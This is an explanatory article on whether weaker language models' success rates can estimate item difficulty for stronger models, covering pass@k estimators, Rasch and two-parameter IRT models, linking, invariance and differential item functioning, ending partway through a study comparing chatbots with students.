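# Can weaker models measure how hard a task will be for stronger models?

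## How difficulty is estimated from models' answers

Developers of language models often measure how hard a task is by giving it to models they already have and counting how often they succeed. They then use the measurement to choose what a stronger model trains on, to test it, or to supervise it. Most of the mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers.

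In *POLARIS*, a recipe for training reasoning models, An, Xie and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 40,000 maths problems from a public training set called DeepScaleR. They had two versions of one open model, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, write eight solutions to each problem, and used the percentage of correct solutions as a proxy for difficulty. Both models got either all eight solutions right or none on most problems, but the two distributions mirrored each other, with the small model's results concentrated at the hard end and the larger model's at the easy end. The 7B model got all eight solutions right on about 14,000 problems, and more than half of them right on about 21,000. A team that had only the small model's results would therefore have overestimated how hard the collection was for the larger model it meant to train.

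An item is one task or question with a right-or-wrong outcome. Source models are the models whose answers are used to estimate difficulty, and the target model is the one the estimate is meant for. An item is easy or hard only relative to its solvers. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also call difficulty relative and dependent on the language model.

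### What might carry over

A team can hope to transfer three different things from source models to a target.

The least demanding requirement is that the items keep the same order of difficulty, so that if the 1.5B model fails problem A more often than problem B, the 7B model does too. A curriculum that runs from easy to hard requires only this ordering.

A team may also want the target's success rate on each item, to find problems that the target solves about half the time or to predict a test score. In the POLARIS case, the success rates clearly did not carry over. The order of difficulty may still have carried over, because a uniform improvement would make every problem easier without changing their order. Two histograms cannot show whether the order held, because they do not match the problems one by one.

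*STEM* (2025), a method for comparing models on a small set of questions, sorts benchmark items into three groups by how the Qwen3 family of models answers them: those the smallest model gets right, those only some models get right, and those even the largest gets wrong. It doesn't rank the items in the last group or give them success rates, so a team has to assess separately whether a stronger target model would solve any of them.

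A ranking can stay much the same even when the rates behind it change. *CritICL* (2026) compares how often weak and strong models from the same family make each type of mistake. The frequencies change with model size, but the ranking of mistake types stays similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for Qwen models and 0.88 for Llama models (1 would mean an identical order). This is only an analogy for item difficulty, since the ranking is of mistake types and not items, but anyone who reuses a small model's difficulty ranking for a larger model is assuming the same pattern.

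### Pass rate and pass@k

The simplest estimate is the pass rate, the share of a model's sampled attempts at an item, called rollouts, that succeed. Language models sample their output with some randomness, so the same model can solve an item on one rollout and fail it on the next. The observed pass rate is therefore a noisy estimate of p, the underlying probability that the model solves the item.

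Pass rates estimated from eight rollouts are noisy. If a model solves a problem in two of eight rollouts, its estimated pass rate is 25%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Eight rollouts also allow only nine possible values, so 40,000 problems fall into nine bins, and the order inside each bin is unknown. A pass rate of zero doesn't show that a problem is impossible for the model, because a model that would solve it 31% of the time still fails all eight rollouts in about one case out of twenty. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a stricter standard and builds its evaluation sets from problems with no success in 128 rollouts. By the same reasoning, the true pass rate on such a problem could still be as high as about 2.3%.

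A related figure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one item with a known p, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An item with a pass rate of 5% has a pass@8 of 34% and a pass@64 of 96%. So a model that "can solve" an item may succeed only once in twenty tries.

In practice nobody knows p, and putting the observed pass rate into the formula gives a biased answer. The standard estimator comes from the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, an early code-writing model. It takes n attempts of which c succeeded, and works out the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

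pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one success in eight attempts, 35 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 50%. Plugging one eighth into the first formula would have given 41%. The estimator assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses because some users of the metric have broken it. It also needs n to be at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that no unbiased estimator exists otherwise, so eight rollouts per problem cannot give an unbiased pass@64.

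For a single model, pass@k rises with the pass rate, so both rank items in the same order. But two models with the same average pass rate on a benchmark can have different average pass@k. Suppose one model solves each of two items half the time, and another always solves the first item and never the second. Both have an average pass rate of 50%, but their average pass@8 is 99.6% and 50%, respectively.

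### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

A pass rate mixes the item with the solver. Item response theory (IRT) tries to pull them apart by giving every solver an ability and every item a difficulty, both on one scale. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 and which many papers call the one-parameter or 1PL model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

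P is the chance that the solver gets the item right, θ is the solver's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, defined as the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of success. A solver whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 88% at two units above and 27% at one unit below. For repeated rollouts, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats the number of successes in N attempts as the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P.

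The formula depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predictions. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a zero point, for instance by setting the average difficulty to zero. A difficulty of 1.3 from one fit is not comparable to 1.3 from another until the two scales are aligned.

With a single source model, the Rasch formula adds no information, because difficulty is then only a re-expression of the pass rate (*Beyond the Singular*, 2025). It is still useful for predicting a stronger model's pass rates. If the small model's ability is set at 0, an item it solves 25% of the time has difficulty 1.1, and an item it solves 75% of the time has difficulty −1.1. A target model with ability 2 should then solve them 71% and 96% of the time. The small model's answers are enough to order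 the items, but predicting these rates also requires the target's ability, which those answers cannot supply. The prediction also assumes that both items keep their difficulties when the solver changes, a property that test theorists call invariance.

The two-parameter model (2PL), which the statistician Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, lets items differ in one more way:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

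Here a is the item's discrimination, a positive number that sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Difficulty, b, is still the ability at which that chance is one half. For multiple-choice questions, a three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, about 25% with four options. This floor raises the chance of success at θ = b above one half.

Discrimination matters for transfer because curves with different slopes cross. Let item X have a = 0.5 and b = 0, and item Y have a = 2 and b = 0.5. A model with ability −1 solves X 38% of the time and Y 5% of the time. A model with ability 2 solves X 73% of the time and Y 95% of the time. X is therefore easier than Y for the weak model but harder for the strong one. This cannot happen in the Rasch model, where all slopes are equal.

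### Who solved an item, and how many did

The usual argument for using IRT instead of a plain average is that an item's difficulty should depend on which models solved it. *RIDE* (2025), which uses IRT to generate harder maths problems, objects that average accuracy gives every model's answers equal weight. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, likewise argue that difficulty should reflect the abilities of the models that solve or fail an item. The argument is right, but it applies in fewer situations than these papers suggest. The invented example below has three models whose abilities are already known from a longer test.

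| Item | Small (ability −2) | Medium (ability 0) | Large (ability 2) | Share solved | Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | not run | 1 of 2 | −1.0 |
| B | not run | wrong | right | 1 of 2 | 1.0 |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | 1 of 3 | 1.1 |
| D | right | wrong | wrong | 1 of 3 | 1.1 |

The Rasch difficulty is the value at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number. For item A, a difficulty of −1 gives Small a 27% chance of success and Medium a 73% chance, so the expected number is one, which matches the one success observed.

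The same share of models solved items A and B, among those that attempted each, but IRT estimates B to be two units harder because stronger models attempted it. The plain average would wrongly treat the two items as equally hard. This situation is common because teams seldom run every model on every problem.

Every model attempted items C and D, and one model solved each. The Rasch model gives the two items the same difficulty, even though the strongest model solved one and the weakest solved the other. This is because the Rasch model uses only the number of successes on each item to estimate difficulty when all solvers attempt all items equally often. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies on the corresponding property for solvers, that the Rasch formula follows if a solver's total score is all one needs to know about its ability. On the maths benchmarks of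 Sun and colleagues, twelve models made equally many attempts at each item, so the fitted 1PL model ranks items in the same order as their average pass rates and changes only the spacing between them.

C and D differ in how well they fit the Rasch model, under which the answers to D are about 55 times less likely than the answers to C. The two-parameter model can reflect this difference in each item's slope, or discrimination. Success on C rises with ability, so C gets a steep slope, while D's slope falls towards zero and the item stops providing evidence about ability. Three answers are far too few to estimate either slope reliably. Discrimination also affects how solvers are rated. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what AI evaluations measure, point out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different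 discrimination.

Patterns like D's are not rare. Among the 25 benchmarks Sun and colleagues used, the stronger of two models did worse on an item in 4% of comparisons on AIME24 (competition maths problems) and 26% on MedQA (medical exam questions). Some of these reversals come from sampling noise and lucky guessing.

Studies disagree on whether the extra parameter in 2PL is worth including. Sun and colleagues compared both versions using a criterion that penalises additional parameters, and it favoured 1PL on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. The 2PL fits had numerical problems on the other four. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) favours 2PL on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discriminations within a benchmark differ about tenfold, and statistical tests reject equal slopes on all eight. But the estimates of individual slopes are unreliable. When the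 researchers split their models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 most discriminating items of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination. That rose to 68% when the researchers added prior assumptions that limit extreme values. A dozen models provide little data for estimating a slope, so the preference for 1PL in Sun and colleagues' comparison probably reflects limited data as well as similar slopes. This is a problem for a team that wants the order of items for a much stronger target, because unequal slopes can reverse that order and are the hardest part of the model to estimate.

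### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Item calibration means estimating an item's difficulty and other properties from solvers' answers. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as the first phase of using IRT, before anyone tests a new model. Confidence calibration means how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

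Confidence calibration and item calibration don't imply each other. A model that assigns 60% to every question on a test where it gets 60% right has perfect confidence calibration, but its confidence doesn't show which questions are harder. A model's own ratings of difficulty can also be a poor guide. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task without solving it, and their ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.185). Item calibration avoids this problem because it estimates difficulty from which questions models get right, regardless of how sure they were.

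### Origins and uses

IRT was developed in the 1950s and 1960s, and large admissions exams such as the GRE still use it. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied it to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They fitted the item parameters to human answers and then scored software on the human scale. By 2019, *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* had proposed replacing the people with "artificial crowds" of models. Kordi and colleagues fit Rasch difficulties to the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset, collected from a public leaderboard.

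Developers use the estimates in three ways. In training, they choose tasks of suitable difficulty, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. In evaluation, knowing how difficult each question is lets them estimate a new model's ability from far fewer questions. In supervision, a stronger model trains on a weaker model's answers. For example, in *POLARIS V2*, An, Li and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter model on the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter maths specialist. A difficulty estimate can help developers decide which of the weaker model's answers to trust.

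## When a difficulty estimate carries over to a stronger model

If an item response model is true, each item has the same difficulty and discrimination in every group of solvers. Weak models' answers would then give the same difficulties as a strong model's, apart from sampling error. Briggs, in *Assumptions and Properties of IRT Models*, compares this property, called invariance, to fitting a straight line: the left and right halves of the data give the same line only if the true relationship is straight. If it bends, a team that calibrates items on weak models may see nothing wrong, because it has only the equivalent of the left half.

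The two sets of difficulties can have different values because each fit has its own zero and unit. For any B and any positive A, replacing θ with Aθ + B, b with Ab + B and a with a/A leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, so every predicted chance of success stays the same. Invariance therefore means that the difficulties from weak models lie on a straight line when plotted against those from strong models.

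### A target two logits above its source

Transfer is easiest to work out in odds, p/(1 − p). A 50% chance has odds of 1, and an 80% chance has odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds is called a logit, and logits are the units of the Rasch scale: a solver's logit on an item is θ − b. For a source and a target attempting the same item, b cancels out:

target's odds = source's odds × exp(θ_target − θ_source).

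If the Rasch model fits, any sample of models can be used to estimate an item's difficulty. *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this "subject-free calibration". A single number, the ability gap between the source and target models, is then enough to convert every source pass rate into a target pass rate.

Suppose the gap is 2 logits, which multiplies the odds of passing by e², or about 7.4. If the source passes an item half the time, the source's odds are 1 and the target's are about 7.4, so the target passes it about 88% of the time.

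| Source pass rate | Target pass rate | Chance that eight source rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 3.3% | 20% | 77% |
| 12% | 50% | 36% |
| 35% | 80% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 0.4% |

Many developers want to train a model on items it passes 20% to 80% of the time. For the stronger model, those are the items the weaker model passes about 3% to 35% of the time. If a team kept the items the weaker model passes 20% to 80% of the time, the stronger model would pass them 65% to 97% of the time. The order of difficulty is the same for both models.

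### Finding the gap through shared items

A team can find the gap by running the target on some of the items the source has attempted, which is the basic idea of linking. Suppose the source passes three shared items 50%, 27% and 12% of the time, and the target passes them 88%, 73% and 50% of the time. The difference is 2 logits on each item, so the team can apply the same shift to the items only the source has attempted. If the differences were instead 0, 2 and 4 logits, they would still average 2, but no single shift would fit all three items, and the Rasch predictions for the rest could be badly wrong.

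Examiners put difficulty estimates on a common scale when two groups of unequal ability take different tests that share some questions, called anchor items. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, lists this among the standard designs for linking. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, work through a case with 20 anchor items. The anchors' difficulties had a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in one fit, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the other. Multiplying the second set by 1.06/0.97, or 1.09, and adding 0.29 puts it on the first scale. The Rasch model already fixes the unit, so the only step is to add 0.33. Cook and Eignor advise using an anchor that is at least 20% as long as the whole test and similar to it in content and statistical properties.

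They also warn that no equating method works adequately between tests of very different difficulty. Linking a weak model to a much stronger one has a similar problem, because an anchor item is useful only if both models sometimes pass it and sometimes fail it. With a gap of 2 logits, the weaker model passes an item halfway between them 27% of the time and the stronger model passes it 73% of the time. With a gap of 6 logits, those rates become 5% and 95%, and a handful of rollouts from either model will often show no variation. Models of intermediate ability can bridge the gap, but each link adds its own error. Linking two benchmarks through models that took both also needs more data than is usually available. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimates that detecting a 10% change of unit would take about 23 to 31 shared models, but the public comparisons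 had six or seven.

Sometimes the stronger model doesn't exist yet, and a team has to guess how much more capable it will be. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same textbook, cites work in which fitted ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If that trend continued, a developer could use it to estimate a planned model's ability.

### Items that no source model solves

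Even if the Rasch model is exactly right, source models cannot measure difficulty beyond a certain level. In the 2-logit example, the source model has a 77% chance of failing all eight rollouts on an item at the hard end of the useful band. When that happens, the results look the same as they would for an item that neither model could ever solve. Many teams drop items with no successes, which here would remove about three quarters of the items at that end of the band.

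A run of failures puts an upper limit on the weaker model's pass rate, p. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives a limit of approximately 3/n. For eight failures, the exact limit is 31%. If the target model is 2 logits stronger, its pass rate on the item could then be anywhere from 0% to 77%.

With a gap of 2 logits, the source has to fail an item about 90 times in a row before we can rule out a target pass rate of 20% or more. Each additional logit multiplies that number by about 2.7, so a gap of 4 logits requires about 650 failures. At that gap, the source passes items in the target's 20–80% band between 0.5% and 7% of the time. Even on the easiest of these items, it fails all eight rollouts more than half the time.

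The source's results also don't show the order of the unsolved items. Two items that the source passes 3% and 0.1% of the time will usually both show zero successes in eight attempts, although a target 2 logits stronger would pass them 19% and 0.7% of the time. In IRT software, a plain maximum-likelihood fit assigns infinite difficulty to an item that every model failed. A fit with a prior, an assumption about where difficulties usually lie, returns a finite estimate, which can hide the problem. If the same models failed two items the same number of times, both items get the same estimate, and its size depends heavily on the prior.

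The problem remains even with many source models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The models' abilities ranged from −2.02 to 3.14, while the items' difficulties ranged from −5.00 to 7.12. The hardest item's difficulty is therefore about four units above the strongest model's ability, and estimating it required extending a fitted curve well beyond the range of observed abilities. Some of the extreme difficulties probably belong to items with nearly flat curves, which have discrimination close to zero. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that the difficulty estimate for such an item is a ratio with a tiny denominator, so a small error can change it greatly.

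### How much a distant solver reveals

Source models lose precision well before they reach the floor. Test theorists measure this with item information, which for an item without guessing is

I = a²p(1 − p),

where p is the solver's chance of success. Information adds up over independent attempts, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. The same formula gives the precision of an item's difficulty when the solver's ability and the item's slope are known. It is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is least predictable. If a model fails an item nearly every time, one more failure was expected and changes the estimate very little.

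Estimating the difficulty of an item with a = 1 to a standard error of half a logit takes roughly the following number of attempts.

| Solver's position | Chance of success | Information per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the item's difficulty | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 logits below | 12% | 0.10 | 38 |
| 4 logits below | 1.8% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 6 logits below | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 1,620 |

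The formula is symmetric, so a model whose ability is far above an item's difficulty is equally uninformative. A team with a fixed rollout budget therefore learns more about hard items from a few attempts by a stronger model than from many attempts by a weak one, unless the stronger model costs far more to run.

Higher discrimination (a) adds information, but only near the item's difficulty. An item with a = 2 provides 1.0 unit of information for a solver at its difficulty and 0.01 for a solver 3 units below. For an item with a = 0.5, the figures are 0.06 and 0.04. The item with a = 2 therefore separates models near its difficulty much better, but a weak source model's results provide less information about it than about the item with a = 0.5.

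### When the order reverses

Invariance does not guarantee that every solver finds the same items hard. Two curves with different slopes cross even if each is identical in every group of solvers. They cross at the ability

θ = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂) / (a₁ − a₂).

Item A has discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 1, and item B has a = 0.5 and b = 0. Their curves cross at an ability of 1.33, where a model passes each item 66% of the time. A model with ability −1 passes A 1.8% of the time and B 38% of the time. A model with ability 3 passes A 98% of the time and B 82% of the time. A curriculum built on the weaker model's results would put A late, among the hard items, even though the stronger model passes it more often than B.

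Two items switch order between the source and target models only if their success curves cross at an ability between those of the two models. The curves of two items with the same difficulty and different slopes cross exactly at that difficulty, so many pairs will switch order if the source is below a cluster of items of similar difficulty and the target is above it.

In principle, a team can predict a reversal by running two weak models. Between abilities −1 and 0, the pass rate on A rises from 1.8% to 12%, or 2 logits, while the pass rate on B rises from 38% to 50%, or half a logit. These increases are the slopes, and extending them gives the ability at which the two pass rates are equal. In practice, with eight rollouts, the weaker model has an 86% chance of failing A every time, which would tell the team almost nothing about A's slope.

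How much slopes vary depends on the benchmark. *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports that the standard deviation of item discrimination (the slope) is 0.14 on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 0.30 on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and 0.61 on ARC Challenge (school science questions). Slopes can differ even more between subjects. In Takayama and Shimizu's fits to MMLU, the mean slope in high school government and politics is about twelve times that in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items have a fitted slope of zero. For those items, a weak model's success rate gives no indication of how much better a strong model will do. Most of these data come from open models that chose an answer without written working, so the flat slopes may reflect guessing at maths more than a permanent property of the questions.

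### What invariance assumes

In their historical review of item response theory, Sijtsma and Junker name two general assumptions: answers are independent once ability is known, and the chance of success rises with ability. The item response models used here also assume that ability is a single number and that the curve relating it to the chance of success has a particular shape. For a difficulty estimate to carry over to another model, both models must also take the test in the same way.

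A single difficulty number fails when items call on skills that improve at different rates. Suppose a source model passes a coding item 12% of the time and a maths item 27% of the time, and the target model is 3 logits better at coding and 1 logit better at maths. The target passes the coding item 73% of the time and the maths item 50% of the time, so the order reverses even though the target is better at both skills. The source models' results may not reveal this problem in advance, because a one-dimensional statistical model fits them well if coding and maths improved together across those models. National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report on comparing school tests, restricts IRT calibration to items that all assess the same material and calls for a large, representative group of test-takers. Weaker models are hardly representative of a stronger model trained in a new way.

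Independence means that, among solvers of equal ability, success on one item doesn't predict success on another. Questions about the same passage often violate it, as do multi-part problems in which each answer depends on the one before. If a model misreads a passage and gets ten questions wrong as a result, the fit treats the errors as ten pieces of evidence, though they are closer to one. The estimated ability, and so the estimated gap, will look more certain than it is.

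Repeated rollouts can create the same false certainty. Jo and Wilson argue that language models' errors shift systematically with phrasing, sampling settings and context, so they are not the random noise that test theory assumes. Running eight rollouts on one wording averages out the randomness of sampling, but not any effect of the wording itself. If an odd phrase confuses the source model but not the target, extra rollouts will only make the team more confident in a difficulty estimate that is too high. Testing several wordings of the question would help more than running more rollouts on one.

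Assuming the wrong curve shape mainly makes predicted success rates less accurate. Suppose a four-option question has a 25% floor from guessing and a difficulty 4 logits above the source's ability. The source passes it 26% of the time. From that rate, a Rasch model, which ignores guessing, would predict that a target 2 logits stronger passes 73% of the time, but the true rate is 34%. If the items' true curves all have the same shape and differ only in position, the model still ranks the items correctly by difficulty. The ranking may be wrong if some items are easier to guess than others.

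On some items, the chance of a right answer even falls as ability rises. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, model each right or wrong answer as the sum of several hidden reasons for giving it. They prove that, in their model, the chance of a right answer can dip only if there are at least two ways to be right. A shortcut might produce such a dip. Weak solvers use it and succeed, better ones distrust it but cannot yet manage the full solution, and the best ones can. In this model, discrimination and difficulty change with ability, so an ordinary two-parameter curve describes the item only near a given ability level. Weak models then measure the item's difficulty for weak models, which may differ from its difficulty for a strong one.

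A language model's score depends on the testing conditions as well as its weights. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two public leaderboards, using the same MMLU questions and item parameters. One leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the other whether its generated answer was right. Ability estimates tended to be higher on the second. Counting the most probable option as the model's answer brought the average scores much closer together, but differences remained for individual models and subjects.

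Tools and thinking time can have larger effects. Costa notes that comparing systems at one fixed inference budget can change their ranking, and describes a recent evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, that controlled both the agent software and the token budget. If a change helped on every item by the same number of logits, the difficulty estimates would still carry over, because the change would count as extra ability. But a calculator helps with arithmetic and not with recalling a date, and a longer thinking budget helps most on problems that need many steps. An item that is hard for a source model without tools may be trivial for a target model that has them. Teams can avoid much of this problem by running the source models with the tools and budget they plan to give the target.

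### Fits with few models

All of this assumes the item parameters are known, but in practice teams estimate them from far fewer solvers than examiners do. Cook and Eignor reported that the SAT, the US college admissions test, typically used 2,500 to 3,000 test-takers per item to fit the three-parameter model, while a team comparing language models may have a dozen solvers.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods on simulated answers across 18,000 conditions. They generated the answers under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few AI models or when the models'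 abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, got a much more favourable result with only 8 to 12 simulated systems. A two-parameter fit recovered the true ranking of the systems with an average rank correlation of at least 0.993, even with up to 70% of the results missing. But in Kang's main simulations, each system had 200 to 1,000 trials on each of six to eight items, and the data came from the same two-parameter model that was then fitted. Kang was also trying to recover the ranking of the systems, which is easier than recovering the parameters of thousands of items. Jiang and colleagues' conditions are closer to those of a team calibrating a large training set.

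More rollouts cannot fully replace more models. Takayama and Shimizu stress that querying one model repeatedly reduces noise without adding a new independent solver. In their simulations, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Less noisy answers do help, though. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probability scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. Averaging many rollouts should help similarly, until the remaining error comes from the peculiarities of the models themselves.

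The number of models can also overstate the number of independent solvers. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* represent 50 combinations of base family and size. Fine-tuned versions of one base model probably share many of its mistakes, so an item that is unusually hard for one popular family would look hard for models in general. The paper regards this overlap as harmless for item parameters, which seems too generous.

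Many fitting methods assume that the source models' abilities follow a bell curve. If the abilities instead form two clusters, small old models and large new ones, the method may stretch or squeeze the scale to fit that assumption. This would distort the spacing of the difficulties, and therefore the predicted pass rates, more than the order of the difficulties. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the assumption does not always hold for language models and proposes a neural-network alternative.

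Human test data often violate the assumption that ability is normally distributed, too. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted 504 sets of human responses with and without this assumption. In more than half, the two fitted ability distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points somewhere on the scale. The effect on item estimates varied between data sets and did not correspond to the effect on people's scores, so Lee recommends checking each reported result separately.

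Unlike human test-takers, language models can attempt the same question many times without remembering it. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter explains how this makes the core of the Rasch model testable. A team measures every model's pass rate on every item, then looks for a single rising curve, of any shape, that fits all the pass rates when it can only be shifted left or right for each item. If one curve fits where the Rasch model did not, only the logistic shape was wrong, and the items keep the same order of difficulty across the models tested. If no curve fits, the items need different slopes, ability has more than one dimension, or some items are faulty. The result applies only to the models tested, so even if the fit is perfect among the source models, the team still has to check it against some of the target's own answers.

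## Finding items that are hard for only one group of models

If one set of difficulties does not fit two groups of models, a few items may be the cause. Suppose a maths problem includes a diagram drawn in text characters, and one family of models saw few such diagrams in training. That family will fail the problem more often than other models that are just as good at maths. Test theorists call this differential item functioning (DIF), which means that solvers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success on the same item. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* describes DIF as a failure of invariance at the item level. DIF makes a source model's pass rate predict the target's less accurately, and if it is large enough, it also changes the items' order of difficulty.

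Two groups can have very different pass rates on an item without any DIF. Suppose every low-ability model passes an item 30% of the time and every high-ability model passes it 80% of the time. If 80 of 100 models in a weak group have low ability, but only 20 of 100 in a strong group do, the weak group passes the item 40% of the time and the strong group 70%. The item has no DIF because models of equal ability do equally well on it, whichever group they are in. Examiners call this difference in pass rates "impact". *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) separates impact from DIF and stresses the need to "compare the comparable".

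DIF is uniform if the item is harder for one group by the same number of logits at every ability. In IRT terms, the item's difficulty differs between the groups but its slope does not. If the slope differs too, the DIF is non-uniform. Its size then depends on ability, and it can change direction, so that the item favours one group among weak solvers and the other among strong ones.

A steep item and a flat item can swap difficulty order between weaker and stronger models because their curves cross. This is not differential item functioning (DIF) as long as each item has the same curve in every group.

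### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their test in 1959 for medical studies of what causes a disease. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test questions. The examiner sorts all solvers into bands by their total score, so that solvers in the same band have roughly the same ability. In each band j, the examiner counts how many solvers in group 1 got the item right (A) and wrong (B), and how many in group 2 got it right (C) and wrong (D). With T as the number of solvers in the band, the common odds ratio is

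α = Σ(A_j D_j / T_j) / Σ(B_j C_j / T_j).

Here is an invented case with two bands of 100 solvers each.

| Ability band | Group 1 right / wrong | Group 2 right / wrong | A × D / T | B × C / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Upper | 45 / 5 | 40 / 10 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Sum | | | 13.5 | 6 |

The common odds ratio is 13.5/6, or 2.25, so a solver in group 1 has 2.25 times the odds of success of an equally able solver in group 2. The ratio is also 2.25 within each band, so the DIF is uniform. But the gap in pass rates narrows from 20 percentage points in the lower band (60% against 40%) to 10 in the upper one (90% against 80%), because the same odds ratio produces a smaller gap when pass rates are high.

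The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so the item is 0.81 logits harder for group 2. Suppose a team calibrates on a source model from group 1, and the target is from group 2 and 2 logits more able. If the source passes the item half the time, the team would predict a pass rate of 88% for the target, but the target would pass it only 77% of the time. The target would also pass it less often than items without DIF that are up to 0.81 logits harder than this one for group 1.

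The testing industry usually reports the result on the delta scale of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE. One logit is 2.35 delta units, and the sign is reversed:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α).

The example gives about −1.9, and the minus sign means that the item is harder for group 2. Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* lists three classes under the ETS rules. Class A is negligible. Class B starts at 0.43 logits (one delta unit) and requires a shift significantly different from zero. Class C, moderate to large, starts at 0.64 logits and requires a shift significantly greater than 0.43.

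The difference in the example, 0.81 logits, is large enough for class C, but class C also requires it to be significantly greater than 0.43. With 200 solvers, the standard error is about 0.34 logits, so the difference would have to be about 1.1 to meet that requirement, and the example falls in class B. With the same percentages and about 620 solvers, it would be in class C. Few comparisons of language models have that many solvers, let alone that many independent ones.

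Statistical significance alone is a poor filter on a large benchmark. Testing each of MMLU's 14,042 questions at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests, will flag about 700 by chance. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* lists other influences on the false alarm rate, including test length, the number of solvers and the difference between the groups' average abilities.

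The test can also miss non-uniform DIF. If the two groups in the example swap results in the upper band only, the odds ratio is 2.25 in the lower band and 0.44 in the upper one. The item's difficulty then differs between the groups by 0.81 logits in each band, but in opposite directions. The common odds ratio is only 1.29, or 0.26 logits, which ETS would call negligible.

### Logistic regression and the comparison of chatbots with students

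Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. For each item, the analyst fits

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G),

where R is the solver's score on the other items and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If adding β₂ improves the fit, the item is harder for one group at equal scores. If adding β₃ improves it further, the size of the difference depends on ability. In the swapped example, with R set to 0 for the lower band and 1 for the upper, β₂ is −0.81 and β₃ is 1.62. Group 2 is therefore 0.81 logits behind in the lower band and 0.81 ahead in the upper one.

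In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used both tests to compare people with language models. They collected 20 answer sheets from each of six chatbots, an older and a newer version from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The human answers came from 931 students who took a 22-question chemistry test and more than 4,800 applicants who took a 40-question university entrance exam. They left out people whose scores fell in ranges where no chatbot scored.

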